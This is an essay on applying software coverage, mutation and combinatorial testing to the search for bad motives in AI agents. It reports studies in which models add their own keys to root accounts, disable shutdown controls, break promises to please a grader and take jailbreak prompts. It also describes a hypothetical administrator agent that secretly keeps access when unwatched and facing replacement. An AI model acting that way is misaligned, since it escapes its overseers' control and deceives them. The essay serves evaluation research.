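# Software test coverage, fuzzing and mutation analysis as models for testing an AI system's motives

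## Why passed tests do not show that a fault is absent

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. It finds many defects, but for nearly every program of practical size it cannot show that none remain, because there are too many possible inputs to try. Software engineers have therefore developed methods to make tests more thorough and to measure how thorough they are.

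Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) safety have a similar problem. To find out whether an AI system has a bad motive, such as a wish to gain power, they usually place the system in constructed situations and watch what it does. When nothing bad happens, they have to decide how much they have learned. Software testers have worked on a version of this question since the 1960s.

### A small program and its tests

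A program is a set of instructions that turns inputs into outputs. Suppose a company grants people temporary access to its computers, and a grant expires on day 30. A programmer writes this:

```
def expired(days):
    if days > 30:
        return True
    return False
```

On day 30 the program wrongly returns False, although the grant has run out, because it uses ">" where the rule calls for ">=". This mistake is a *fault*, a defect in the program itself. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), a survey of the field, distinguishes a fault from a *failure*, which is a run that produces a wrong output. Here the program fails only on day 30 and behaves like a correct one on every other day.

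A *test suite* is a set of inputs on which someone runs the program. Suppose the programmer's suite has two inputs, day 5 and day 90. The *test oracle* is whatever determines whether each output is right. Here it is the company's rule, under which the grant is valid on day 5 and expired on day 90. The program passes both tests with the fault still in it.

*Coverage* is the fraction of some list of things, such as the lines of the program, that a test suite exercises. The two tests reach full line coverage, since between them they run every line, and they miss the fault anyway. *Fuzzing* is testing with large numbers of automatically generated inputs, and it would expose this fault if the generator happened to produce the number 30. *Mutation analysis* consists in planting known faults in copies of the program, called *mutants*, and counting how many of them the test suite can tell from the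 original. If a tester changed ">" to ">=" in a copy, both tests would give the same results as before, which is a sign that the suite needs a test at day 30. (The change happens to repair the program, but the tester need not know that.)

### Dijkstra's maxim

The best-known statement of the limits of testing comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. At a NATO conference on software engineering in Rome in October 1969, his American colleague Alan Perlis argued that much of the complexity of programs is spurious and that well-chosen test cases would exhaust the problem. In the conference report (1969), Dijkstra's remark follows directly: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." A longer wording, which ends "but never to show their absence", appears in his working paper for the conference, *Structured programming*, and in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970),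 his manuscript EWD249. The first version of that manuscript dates from August 1969.

The argument in the *Notes* starts with a circuit, in a machine at Dijkstra's university, that multiplied two 27-bit integers (whole numbers of 27 binary digits). There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 million billion. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. A modern processor that does a billion multiplications a second could try them all in about seven months. But two 64-bit integers, a common size today, form 2^128 pairs, which would take the same processor roughly 10^22 years.

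Dijkstra accepted that the machine will compute almost none of those products over its lifetime. He argued that its users still need every one of them to be right, because nobody knows in advance which few it will have to compute.

Testing a sample of inputs does not show that the rest work. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can try only a negligible fraction of the pairs, and the sample may miss whole classes of critical cases. In a shorter essay of July 1970, *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, Dijkstra added that random sampling will reveal only the most obvious blunders. He proposed studying the mechanism's internal structure, because someone who understands it may be able to show that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. Tony Hoare described a similar approach in Rome, in which tests establish the base cases of a proof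 and an inductive argument extends the result to all other data.

Peter Lucas, who worked on a formal method for describing programming languages, told the same conference that such reasoning had revealed an error in how a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions) allocated storage. The compiler's writers and the product tests had both missed the error, and Lucas thought that random tests would not easily have found it either.

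The difficulty grows with the size of the program. If a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of about p^N. A program with a thousand components, each 99% likely to be correct, has about one chance in 23,000 of being entirely correct.

The maxim does not hold when a program accepts so few inputs that a tester can run them all. If the oracle is sound, passing every test then proves that the program has no fault. For the `expired` function, 366 runs would cover every input if no grant ever lasted more than a year. Hillel Wayne describes another exception in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. A tester divides the inputs into classes, proves that if the program is right for one member of a class it is right for all of them, and then tests one member of each. For some limited classes of faults,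 a finite set of tests is also provably enough to show that none is present.

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* that passed tests show the absence of errors if the rule for choosing the tests is both *reliable* and *valid*. A rule is reliable if a program that passes one test suite satisfying the rule passes all such suites. It is valid if, for every fault, some suite that satisfies the rule reveals it. As Zhu and colleagues recount, researchers soon recognised that no computable rule meets both conditions, and they turned to practical approximations.

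Even a proof shows only that a program conforms to its specification, as Wayne points out, and the specification may be wrong or incomplete. This matters for AI because nobody has written a formal specification of "does not seek power". Nor can anyone yet apply Dijkstra's approach to a large AI model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. Researchers can learn something from examining the model's internals, but not enough to reason from a few tested cases to all the rest. For now, most of the evidence about motives comes from samples of behaviour.

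### Searching for a motive

*Motivational search* means running an AI system through many scenarios to find out whether it has a particular bad motive. A *scenario* is a constructed situation in which the system acts, including its instructions, its tools, the other parties and any events that occur. A search has a *null result* if it ends without finding the target behaviour.

Power-seeking is one motive that researchers look for. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) defines it by behaviour, as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the assigned task requires. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) also includes a cause. In *misaligned* power-seeking, problems with a system's objectives lead it to try to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. The worry does not depend on any particular objective, because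 money, computing capacity and continued operation give a system more options, and more options help with nearly any goal.

The other is reward-seeking. Developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a *grader*, usually automated, scores the model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scores well. A model may come to aim at the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some internal picture of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what will score well. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model do the same things, so a good score on a safety test does not show which one was tested.

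Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed by further training copies of it on invented documents about what its grader rewards. The model was a late snapshot of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The copy whose documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task broke an explicit promise in 87% of runs, compared with 9% for the copy whose documents described a grader that rewards honesty. Someone who had tested only the second copy would have thought the model fairly honest.

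When a developer searches for a motive and does not find it, the evidence that the motive is absent comes from only a sample of inputs. Carlsmith calls a system *fully aligned* if it never misbehaves because of its objectives on any physically possible input, and *practically aligned* if it never does so on the inputs it will actually receive. Practical alignment is what matters in the end, but the developer, like Dijkstra's users with their multiplier, does not know which inputs are coming. The developer would therefore like to establish that the system has no wish for power, because that would cover the situations nobody has tried, much as an argument from structure covers untested multiplications.

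### An agent that administers computers

A company might let an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, administer its computers. The agent creates accounts, repairs services and installs updates. Some of these jobs require administrator rights, which it should give up afterwards. The company wants to know whether the agent is inclined to keep access it does not need. In one test scenario, the agent might repair the login service, where it could secretly leave a key for itself. In others, its rights might expire halfway through a job, or it might learn that a different agent will replace it next week. The inclination might show in all of these scenarios or, like the fault at day 30, only in one that nobody thought of.

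Azarm and colleagues built a real test much like this one. They put seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 (newer models have since replaced both), in charge of an isolated Linux machine, under the rule that an administrator should have no more privileges than the job requires. In one task the model had to set up secure remote login. Also adding its own key to the list of keys that open the most powerful account counted as a sign of power-seeking. An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 completed tasks, or 1.82%, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of these.

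The reviewers also sampled the tasks that the judge had passed as harmless. They agreed with it every time, and Azarm and colleagues assumed that the same held for all 2,749. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but argue that repeatedly failing to observe something is inductive evidence that it is rare, if it happens at all. That is a fair inference about runs like those in the sample, but it covers fewer situations than a reader might expect from the figure of 2,800. Every model worked through the same ten tasks in the same order under four versions of the instructions, and repeated this ten times, so each met only forty different set-ups.

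Grok-4 Fast, one of the seven models, had a power-seeking rate of zero, but it also tended to give up on hard tasks after four or five turns. Across all the models, power-seeking was about nine times as common in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns as in those that took five or fewer, so Grok's zero rate may reflect its short runs more than good motives.

To check whether their method could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to acquire extra privileges and to persist when someone tried to stop it. The judge flagged all 40 runs. This is good evidence that the judge can recognize power-seeking, but much weaker evidence that the scenarios would bring it out in a model that had not been told to seek power. A model under such orders can follow them in almost any scenario, while a model with its own motive might need an opportunity that the ten routine tasks do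 not provide.

A second search of this kind shows how much the choice of scenarios matters. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. Each task had eight variants, and each variant was run three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them (5.1%). Three of the tasks accounted for 84.9% of these cases. The models took the shortcut in roughly one run in ten on those three tasks, but in only 13 of 960 runs on the other four. A tester who had written only those four would have reported a much lower rate. The rate also depended on the variant. Blocking the official procedure raised it by 15.7 percentage points, whereas telling the models that success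 was critical had no comparable effect.

### Software terms and their AI counterparts

The comparison between testing software and testing an AI system's motives relies on paired terms. The counterpart of a mutant is a *model organism*, an AI model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known bad behaviour or goal.

| Software testing | Motivational search | Does the pairing hold? |
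|---|---|---|
| Program | AI model, with its tools and instructions | Doubtful: a model may recognise a test and behave differently |
| Input | Scenario | Mostly, though the same scenario can lead to different runs |
| Test suite | Set of scenarios | Yes |
| Test oracle | Person or AI judge who reads the record of a run | Doubtful: the right verdict is often unclear |
| Fault | Bad motive | Doubtful: the same action can have several causes |
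| Failure | Run in which the motive leads to bad behaviour | Yes, if the motive is the cause |
| Mutant | Model organism | Doubtful: an implanted goal may differ from one that arises in ordinary training |

Treating a motive as the equivalent of a software fault is already a problem in the two searches above. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues state that their label describes a type of action, not its cause. In the administrator test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of power-seeking, 5.56% after correction. When Azarm and colleagues reread the flagged runs, they attributed some of the behaviour to hallucination. The model had seen the names of upcoming tasks in its queue, guessed what they required and started on them without being asked. Nobody can point to where a wish for more access would be in Gemini, the way a programmer can point to the faulty ">" and correct it.

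## Coverage of code and of neural networks

A *coverage criterion* lists what a test suite must exercise. Programmers measure coverage to find parts of a program that no test has reached, and sometimes to decide that they have tested enough. Experiments on real programs support the first use more than the second. Since 2017 researchers have also tried to measure coverage inside neural networks, including, more recently, language models. If that worked, testers searching a model for bad motives could report how much of it they had examined.

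### Three criteria applied to one function

Suppose the company changes its rule for temporary access. A grant still expires on day 30, but while it runs an employee may use it only when on call or with a manager's approval. A programmer writes this:

```
def has_access(days, on_call, approved):
    access = False
    if days < 30 and on_call or approved:
        access = True
    return access
```

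Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the function grants access to anyone who is on call during the grant and, on any day, to anyone with a manager's approval. An approved employee therefore keeps access after the grant has run out. The programmer should have put brackets around `on_call or approved`.

*Statement coverage* is the fraction of the program's executable statements that the tests run. One test can reach 100% here. On day 5, for an employee who is on call and has no approval, all four statements run and the function correctly grants access, so the test does not reveal the fault.

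*Decision coverage* is the fraction of branches that the tests take. The test on day 5 takes only the branch on which the `if` line is true. A second test, on day 90 with the other inputs unchanged, takes the false branch, which completes decision coverage. The function correctly refuses access, so this test passes and the fault remains undetected.

The `if` line combines three *conditions*, which are simple expressions that are either true or false. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) requires tests which show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For every condition, two tests must differ in that condition alone and lead to different outcomes. These four tests meet the requirement:

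| Test | Day | On call | Approved | Function's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | yes | no | access | access |
| B | 90 | yes | no | no access | no access |
| C | 5 | no | no | no access | no access |
| D | 5 | no | yes | access | access |

Tests A and B isolate the day, A and C isolate being on call, and C and D isolate the approval. All four pass, so a suite with full MC/DC can miss this fault. A tester could instead have isolated the approval by comparing B with a test on day 90 for an employee who is on call and approved. That suite would also have full MC/DC, but the new test would fail and expose the fault. In Goodenough and Gerhart's terms, MC/DC is not a reliable criterion, because one suite that satisfies it passes and another fails.

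Running all eight combinations of the three conditions would certainly expose the missing brackets, but the number of combinations doubles with every added condition. A decision with ten conditions needs 1,024 tests to cover every combination, whereas MC/DC can often be reached with eleven. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) report in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* that the aviation standard DO-178B requires developers to test the most critical aircraft software with a suite that has full MC/DC. Its successor, DO-178C, kept the requirement.

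None of these criteria can detect code that the programmer forgot to write. If access should also end when an employee leaves the company, but nobody wrote a condition for that, the tests can reach full coverage without checking that case.

### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

A test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never runs, so low coverage is a good reason to write more tests. The value of high coverage is less clear. Inozemtseva and Holmes studied it in five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines, including the charting library JFreeChart and the date library Joda Time. They made 31,000 suites by drawing at random from the developers' tests: 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, and so on, up to suites of 3,000 tests where a program had enough. For each suite, they measured coverage and counted how many mutants (copies of the program with planted faults) it killed.

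Suites with higher coverage killed many more mutants. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if ranking the suites by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by kills, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It was between 0.79 and 0.95 for every program and every type of coverage. But larger suites have higher coverage and kill more mutants simply because they contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was always lower, typically low or moderate. For Joda Time it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, a library for reading Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the suite.

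The stricter criteria did hardly any better than statement coverage. Suites ranked similarly on every type of coverage, with a tau of at least 0.91 between any two types. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that the aviation rule may raise costs without necessarily raising quality. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured a relative of MC/DC that requires every combination of conditions. Their random suites also rarely reached very high coverage, whereas the rule requires full coverage, and some earlier studies had found that coverage begins to matter only when it is very high.

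At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues (2014) presented nearly the opposite result. They studied about 250 Java projects, using each project's full test suite rather than samples from it. Statement coverage correlated strongly with the share of mutants killed, more strongly than branch or path coverage did. Adding suite size to their statistical model did not improve its predictions.

Gopinath and Holmes later worked together on *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen and colleagues, 2020), which traces the disagreement to the design of the experiments. Gopinath's team had compared whole suites across projects, while Inozemtseva and Holmes had compared randomly drawn sets of tests within a project. Within a project, size and coverage rise together so closely that holding one fixed removes most of the variation in the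 other, so a correlation computed from what remains must be weaker. Chen and colleagues consider it a mistake to ask which of the two "explains" fault detection. They add that nobody builds a test suite by drawing a fixed number of tests at random.

They found a further problem in studies that record whether a suite catches one particular fault. (It does not apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who scored each suite by the fraction of mutants it killed.) If nearly every suite catches the fault, or nearly none does, coverage has little left to predict, and the correlation is low however good the criterion is. Suppose a suite catches the fault with probability p and the coverage scores follow a bell curve. The highest possible correlation is then

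r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where z is the point on the standard bell curve that a fraction p of cases exceed. This comes to 0.80 when p is one half and only 0.58 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. In one of the programs, 23 of 6,068 available tests revealed a certain fault. A random tenth of the tests misses all 23 with a probability of about 0.9^23, or 9%, so 91% of such suites catch the fault and the correlation cannot exceed 0.56. Someone who applied the usual rules of thumb would call even a perfect predictor moderate.

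Chen and colleagues then ran a comparison closer to what developers do, using 231 real faults that programmers had made and fixed. For each fault, they went through the developers' tests in random order, keeping only those that raised coverage, until no test could raise it further. They repeated this 100 times per fault and compared the results with random suites of the same size. On average, selecting by coverage found more faults than selecting at random. Until coverage stopped rising, it also did at least as well as selecting tests by the mutants they killed. After that, only mutants were useful for choosing further tests, so the best procedure overall was to select by coverage first and then by mutants.

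Full coverage still left many of the real faults undetected. When Chen and colleagues reduced a suite that caught a fault to a smaller one with the same coverage, the smaller suite often missed the fault. Suites reduced in a way that preserved the killed mutants mostly still caught it. Another part of the study used a larger pool of tests, some generated automatically, and for about 30% of the faults, only one test in the pool revealed the fault. A random suite must contain half the pool to have an even chance of catching such a fault.

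Given these results, coverage is a reasonable guide to which test to add next but weak evidence that no fault remains. When a search for a motive finds nothing, testers need evidence that the search didn't miss it. If the administrator agent's inclination to keep access shows in only one scenario out of thousands, it resembles the faults that only one test reveals, and a search could easily miss it despite high coverage.

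### Neuron coverage

Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network. A network consists of layers of *neurons*, units that each combine the previous layer's outputs into a single number, the neuron's *activation*. Training sets the *weights*, which determine how much each of those outputs counts. The same few lines of code do this arithmetic for every input, so any input runs nearly all of them. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that for most of the networks tested, a single random input reached 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

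They proposed counting neurons instead. If N is the set of neurons, T the set of test inputs, out(n, x) the activation of neuron n on input x, and t a threshold such as 0, then

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|.

In their example, a picture of a red car activates five of the eight neurons in a toy network, which gives a *neuron coverage* of 5/8, or 0.625. (Their printed formula has "for all x", but their definition in words counts a neuron once any input has activated it, as does the definition in *RobOT* (2021), a later testing method.)

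DeepXplore is also a program that searches for failures. It takes several networks trained for the same task and starts from an input on which they agree. It alters the input in small steps, each chosen to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a neuron that no test has activated yet. The disagreement is the test oracle, since if one driving network steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong. Pei and colleagues applied it to fifteen networks totaling 132,057 neurons and found thousands of wrong outputs. One driving network correctly turned left at a bend but steered into the guardrail when the same picture was slightly darker.

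These failures are real, but they are poor evidence for neuron coverage, because the search was looking for disagreement as well as for new neurons. Pei and colleagues warned that high neuron coverage alone may not expose many errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) presents preliminary evidence that most of the search's success came from looking for disagreement. Inputs altered to fool a network occur throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural inputs are sparse in it. A search that tries to fool the network will therefore find failures whether or not the coverage figure is meaningful.

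Other researchers tested the measure more directly. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that raising coverage does not help make a network more robust. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, took existing methods for generating inputs that fool a network and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. This should have produced better test suites if neuron coverage measured thoroughness, but they found that the new suites exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and concentrated the network's errors on fewer kinds of answer. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, returned to similar doubts raised by Yan and colleagues, who had found that a coverage-driven method did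 worse than its competitor.

A programmer writes a line of code to do a particular job, and a test that runs the line carries out that job. Nobody assigns a job to a neuron, which helps to explain these results. Pei and colleagues drew neurons labelled "nose" and "wheel" to explain their method, but noted that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular feature. The threshold is also arbitrary, and a neuron just above it may have almost no influence on the output. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) tried to fix this by identifying the parts of a network that matter most to its decisions, then judging the diversity of a test suite by those parts.

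### Coverage criteria for language models

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its *attention layers* combine information from different places in the text, and its *feed-forward layers* process the result. Most attempts to measure coverage in language models have used *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests) or other harmful prompts as tests.

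Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tried the older neuron criteria on four open models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. Many of the criteria were impractical. Some require the range of every neuron over the whole training set, and storing the internal states for just 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes. Five were feasible. Zhou and colleagues measured each one on 1,500 ordinary prompts, then added either 500 paraphrases of those prompts or 500 jailbreaks. A good criterion should rise little with the paraphrases and a lot with the jailbreaks. In the attention layers, the average increases over the four models were these:

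| What the criterion counts | Increase from 500 paraphrases | Increase from 500 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons above a threshold (neuron coverage) | 3.16% | 15.23% |
| Neurons that were ever among the ten most active | 7.50% | 17.37% |
| Distinct patterns of most active neurons | 33.02% | 32.99% |
| Clusters of similar layer outputs | 24.09% | 45.88% |
| Spread of activations in each layer | 2.77% | 44.03% |

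The count of patterns rose by a third in both cases, as did the number of prompts. Almost every new prompt produced a new pattern, so the measure did little more than count prompts. Zhou and colleagues judged plain neuron coverage and the count of highly active neurons to be relatively effective, since both distinguished paraphrases from jailbreaks and behaved similarly across the models. In the feed-forward layers, though, the jailbreaks raised neuron coverage by only 2.96%.

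The results for individual models suggest that these figures reflect unusual text more than broken safeguards. Two of the models, OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, had no safety training for a jailbreak to get around, yet jailbreaks raised neuron coverage in the attention layers most in Pythia, by 24%. Harmful requests without a jailbreak raised Pythia's coverage by only 7.5%. Zhou and colleagues note that jailbreaks often contain odd templates and instructions. They also trained a detector that used activations to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, with an average accuracy of 93.61%. The detector is useful for catching attacks, but recognising an unusual prompt does not measure how much of a model's behaviour a test suite has explored.

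*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines nine coverage criteria for language models. Four summarise the output of each attention unit by its mean, variance, skewness or kurtosis (the last two describe the shape of a distribution), divide the possible range into sections, and count the sections that the tests reach. Three track neurons in the feed-forward layers over a whole answer, which the original neuron coverage did not do. One of these three counts a neuron only if it is active at more than a set number of steps. The last two criteria concern the model's uncertainty about its next token, and measure how much of the range of that uncertainty the tests cover.

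To check whether the criteria reflect variety, Xie and colleagues compared sets of 1,000 test questions from one, two, three or all of the categories in TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer wrongly. All nine figures rose with the number of categories in nearly every comparison. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, the share of neurons that were ever among the most active rose from 19% to 32%. The share that ever passed a fixed threshold was already 91% with a single category. Like statement coverage, this second figure is a weak measure of how widely a suite ranges, because a narrow set of tests comes close to the maximum.

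Xie and colleagues also used the criteria to guide a search, keeping a changed prompt in the pool if it increased coverage. On LLaMA 2, 76% of the resulting tests produced a false or toxic answer, compared with 57% for rival methods. On Vicuna, the figures were 49% and 43%. The fixed-threshold criterion usually gave the best results, even though it measures variety poorly. Chen and colleagues similarly found that coverage of programs helped to choose the next test even where full coverage was a weak guarantee. The defects in Xie and colleagues' tests were false statements and toxic text, which a second model can recognise in a single answer.

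The most selective of these proposals is *RACC* (February 2026). Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that most of the activity in a language model has nothing to do with safety and only adds noise to a coverage figure. They begin with 100 harmful prompts and record the model's *hidden state* for each, the long list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions along which these states vary most. For a new prompt x, the activation of direction j is

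f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ),

where h(x) is the hidden state, μ is the average over the 100 prompts, and v_j is the direction. The simplest of the six RACC criteria is the fraction of directions that at least one test activates above a threshold. Another is the fraction of directions that rank among the strongest for at least one test, and a third measures how many levels of intensity the tests reach along each direction. The last three deal with combinations, such as the pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together.

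Wei and colleagues tested RACC on three models with about 7 billion parameters and two collections of harmful prompts. When they added harmless prompts to a suite of harmful ones, scores on the neuron criteria rose by an average of 22% on one collection and 43% on the other, while scores on the RACC criteria rose by 1% and 3%. When they replaced some of the harmful prompts with harmless ones, the neuron scores still rose but the RACC scores fell. Drawing 100 prompts from ten categories of harm instead of two raised the RACC score by 52% and the neuron score by 1%.

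The results for jailbreaks are less settled. In the main experiment, adding jailbreaks raised the average RACC score by more than adding the same number of ordinary harmful prompts did. But in further runs on Vicuna with different thresholds, jailbreaks raised coverage by less in most of the settings Wei and colleagues list, although they describe these runs as confirming that jailbreaks raise it by more. There is better evidence that RACC is insensitive to harmless prompts than that it picks out dangerous ones.

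RACC coverage also depends on the prompts that define the directions. Wei and colleagues built versions from only two categories of harm and then tested suites from other categories. These suites scored 25% lower on average than suites from the original two. Wei and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the criteria measure specific concepts. It also means that full RACC coverage refers only to the kinds of harm in the first 100 prompts.

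The directions seem to capture the subject of a prompt more than anyone's intention. The method subtracts the average of the harmful prompts, so it finds how they differ from one another. Wei and colleagues label the resulting directions with topics such as violence, harassment and self-harm. In one of their case studies, the prompt that added the most pairs of directions was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 directions together, which makes 276 pairs.

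### What it would mean to exercise a goal

Suppose researchers found a direction in the administrator agent's hidden state that is active whenever administrator rights are involved. It would be active when the agent reads the instruction to give up those rights, when it explains to a colleague why nobody should keep them, and when it removes an old account. A few dozen routine tasks would fully cover the direction. But those tasks might never give the agent a chance to keep its rights unnoticed, so the coverage would be no evidence of what the agent would do if it had that chance.

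A goal changes a system's behaviour only where it favours an action the system would not otherwise take. An agent that wants more access and an agent that wants only to finish its work will both ask for administrator rights when the task requires them. A scenario exercises the wish for access if the agent can keep the rights afterwards and an agent with that wish would, at least sometimes, keep them when the other would not. Activations inside the model do not show that a scenario exercises this wish, because a model can represent access, reward or shutdown without wanting or fearing any of them.

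A criterion that bears on motives would therefore have to track something closer to the agent's reasons for acting. It would have to identify an internal variable that represents what an action would do for the suspected goal, such as how much access the agent would have afterwards, and show that this variable affects the choice. MC/DC is a useful model because it counts a condition as covered only after two tests have shown that the condition can change the outcome by itself. Wei and colleagues note that researchers can use directions in a hidden state to steer a model as well as to describe it. A tester could therefore raise or lower the supposed variable while keeping the scenario fixed, and see whether the agent's action changes. The tester would also have to check which way the action changes, because an obedient agent may track its access in order to give it back.

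Højmark and colleagues' experiment on reward-seeking has roughly this form, although they changed the model's beliefs by further training and did not measure coverage. Their two copies of o3 broke a promise at very different rates. This is evidence that beliefs about the grader affected the decision, which counting active neurons could not have established.

Coverage of a model's goals also has no known denominator. A programmer who sees 80% statement coverage can read the other 20% of the statements, but nobody has a list of the goals a language model might have. If a search never activates a variable for the value of keeping access, the model may have no such variable, the scenarios may not have been the kind that would activate it, or the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong place. A low coverage figure would not distinguish between these explanations, and the developer would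 most like to know whether the first is true.

Internal criteria also require access to the model's hidden states, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. Wei and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion parameters and leave open whether their method works on the largest models. The features of a scenario are easier to list. Testers can decide in advance to vary whether the agent could keep its access, whether anyone would notice, and whether the official procedure is blocked, and then count the combinations they have tried.

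## Coverage of a space of scenarios

Testers can measure *black-box* coverage, which requires no knowledge of how the system works inside, by counting combinations of scenario features. They list a few values for each feature, and each combination of values is a *coverage cell*. A cell is covered once at least one scenario has that combination. The total number of cells is known only because the testers set it when they choose the features.

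### Five features with four values each

For the agent that administers a company's computers, a tester might choose these features:

| Feature | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access it could keep | Reading logs | One service | All user accounts | Full administrator rights |
| Oversight | A person approves each step | A person reads the log daily | An automatic monitor | None |
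| Role | Repairing services | Managing accounts | Installing updates | Supervising other agents |
| Goal conflict | None | Giving up its rights will delay the job | Another agent will replace it | A colleague orders it to stop |
| Time pressure | None | One day left | One hour left | Deadline missed |

Five features with four values each make 4^5 = 1,024 combinations. A tester could perhaps run them all, but ten such features would make more than a million. *Combinatorial testing* needs fewer tests because it covers the combinations of only a few features at a time. *Pairwise* coverage requires that, for any two features, every pair of their values occurs in at least one scenario. *T-way* coverage requires the same of every combination of values for any t features.

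Two features alone have 16 pairs of values, so pairwise coverage takes at least 16 scenarios, and here 16 are enough. Each entry in the grid below is one scenario. Its row gives the access, its column the oversight, and its three digits the role, goal conflict and time pressure, in that order.

| | Oversight 1 | Oversight 2 | Oversight 3 | Oversight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access 1** | 111 | 222 | 333 | 444 |
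| **Access 2** | 234 | 143 | 412 | 321 |
| **Access 3** | 342 | 431 | 124 | 213 |
| **Access 4** | 423 | 314 | 241 | 132 |

Every pair occurs exactly once. For example, an agent that supervises others (role 4) and has one day left (time pressure 2) appears only in the second row.

Suppose the agent secretly keeps its access only when it could keep full administrator rights, nobody is watching, another agent is about to replace it, and it has missed its deadline. Its role makes no difference. Only the scenario in the bottom right corner combines full rights with no oversight. In that scenario the agent faces replacement but still has a day before its deadline, so the search doesn't find the behavior.

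The same reasoning gives the odds for any motive that depends on four features. Two of the four settings pick out a single scenario, and the other two match only by luck. If the tester has no idea which settings matter, the chance is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. A well-chosen set of 64 scenarios covers every triple. Three settings then pick out one scenario, and the fourth matches with a chance of 1/4. The table gives the chance that a suite contains at least one scenario in which the motive could show:

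| Features that must coincide | 16 scenarios | 64 scenarios | 256 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Four | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Five | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/4 |

A carefully designed set of scenarios is much better than a random set at covering the combinations it was built to cover, but hardly better at covering larger ones. Sixteen random scenarios have about a 64% chance of including a given pair of settings, while the grid is certain to include it. For a given combination of four settings, the chance is 6.1% with random scenarios and 6.25% with the grid. Even when the tests include the right situation, the agent may still behave well on a particular run, so each cell needs several runs.

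Covering every combination of values for any t features takes few extra tests as features are added, but many more as t increases. According to *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), the number of tests for n features with v values each grows in proportion to v^t log n, so raising t by one multiplies it by roughly v. For ten features with four values each, covering every triple takes 151 tests, while random generation would take over 900.

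### How many conditions real failures need

The value of a pairwise suite depends on how many features usually have to coincide before a fault shows. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began to study this for ordinary software in 1999. For example, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, went through 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data. The 2010 guide compares their results with those for other kinds of software. Its figures are the percentage of failures that a given number of conditions, or fewer, were enough to trigger:

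| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | | 99 | 96 | | 100 |
| 6 | | 100 | 100 | | |

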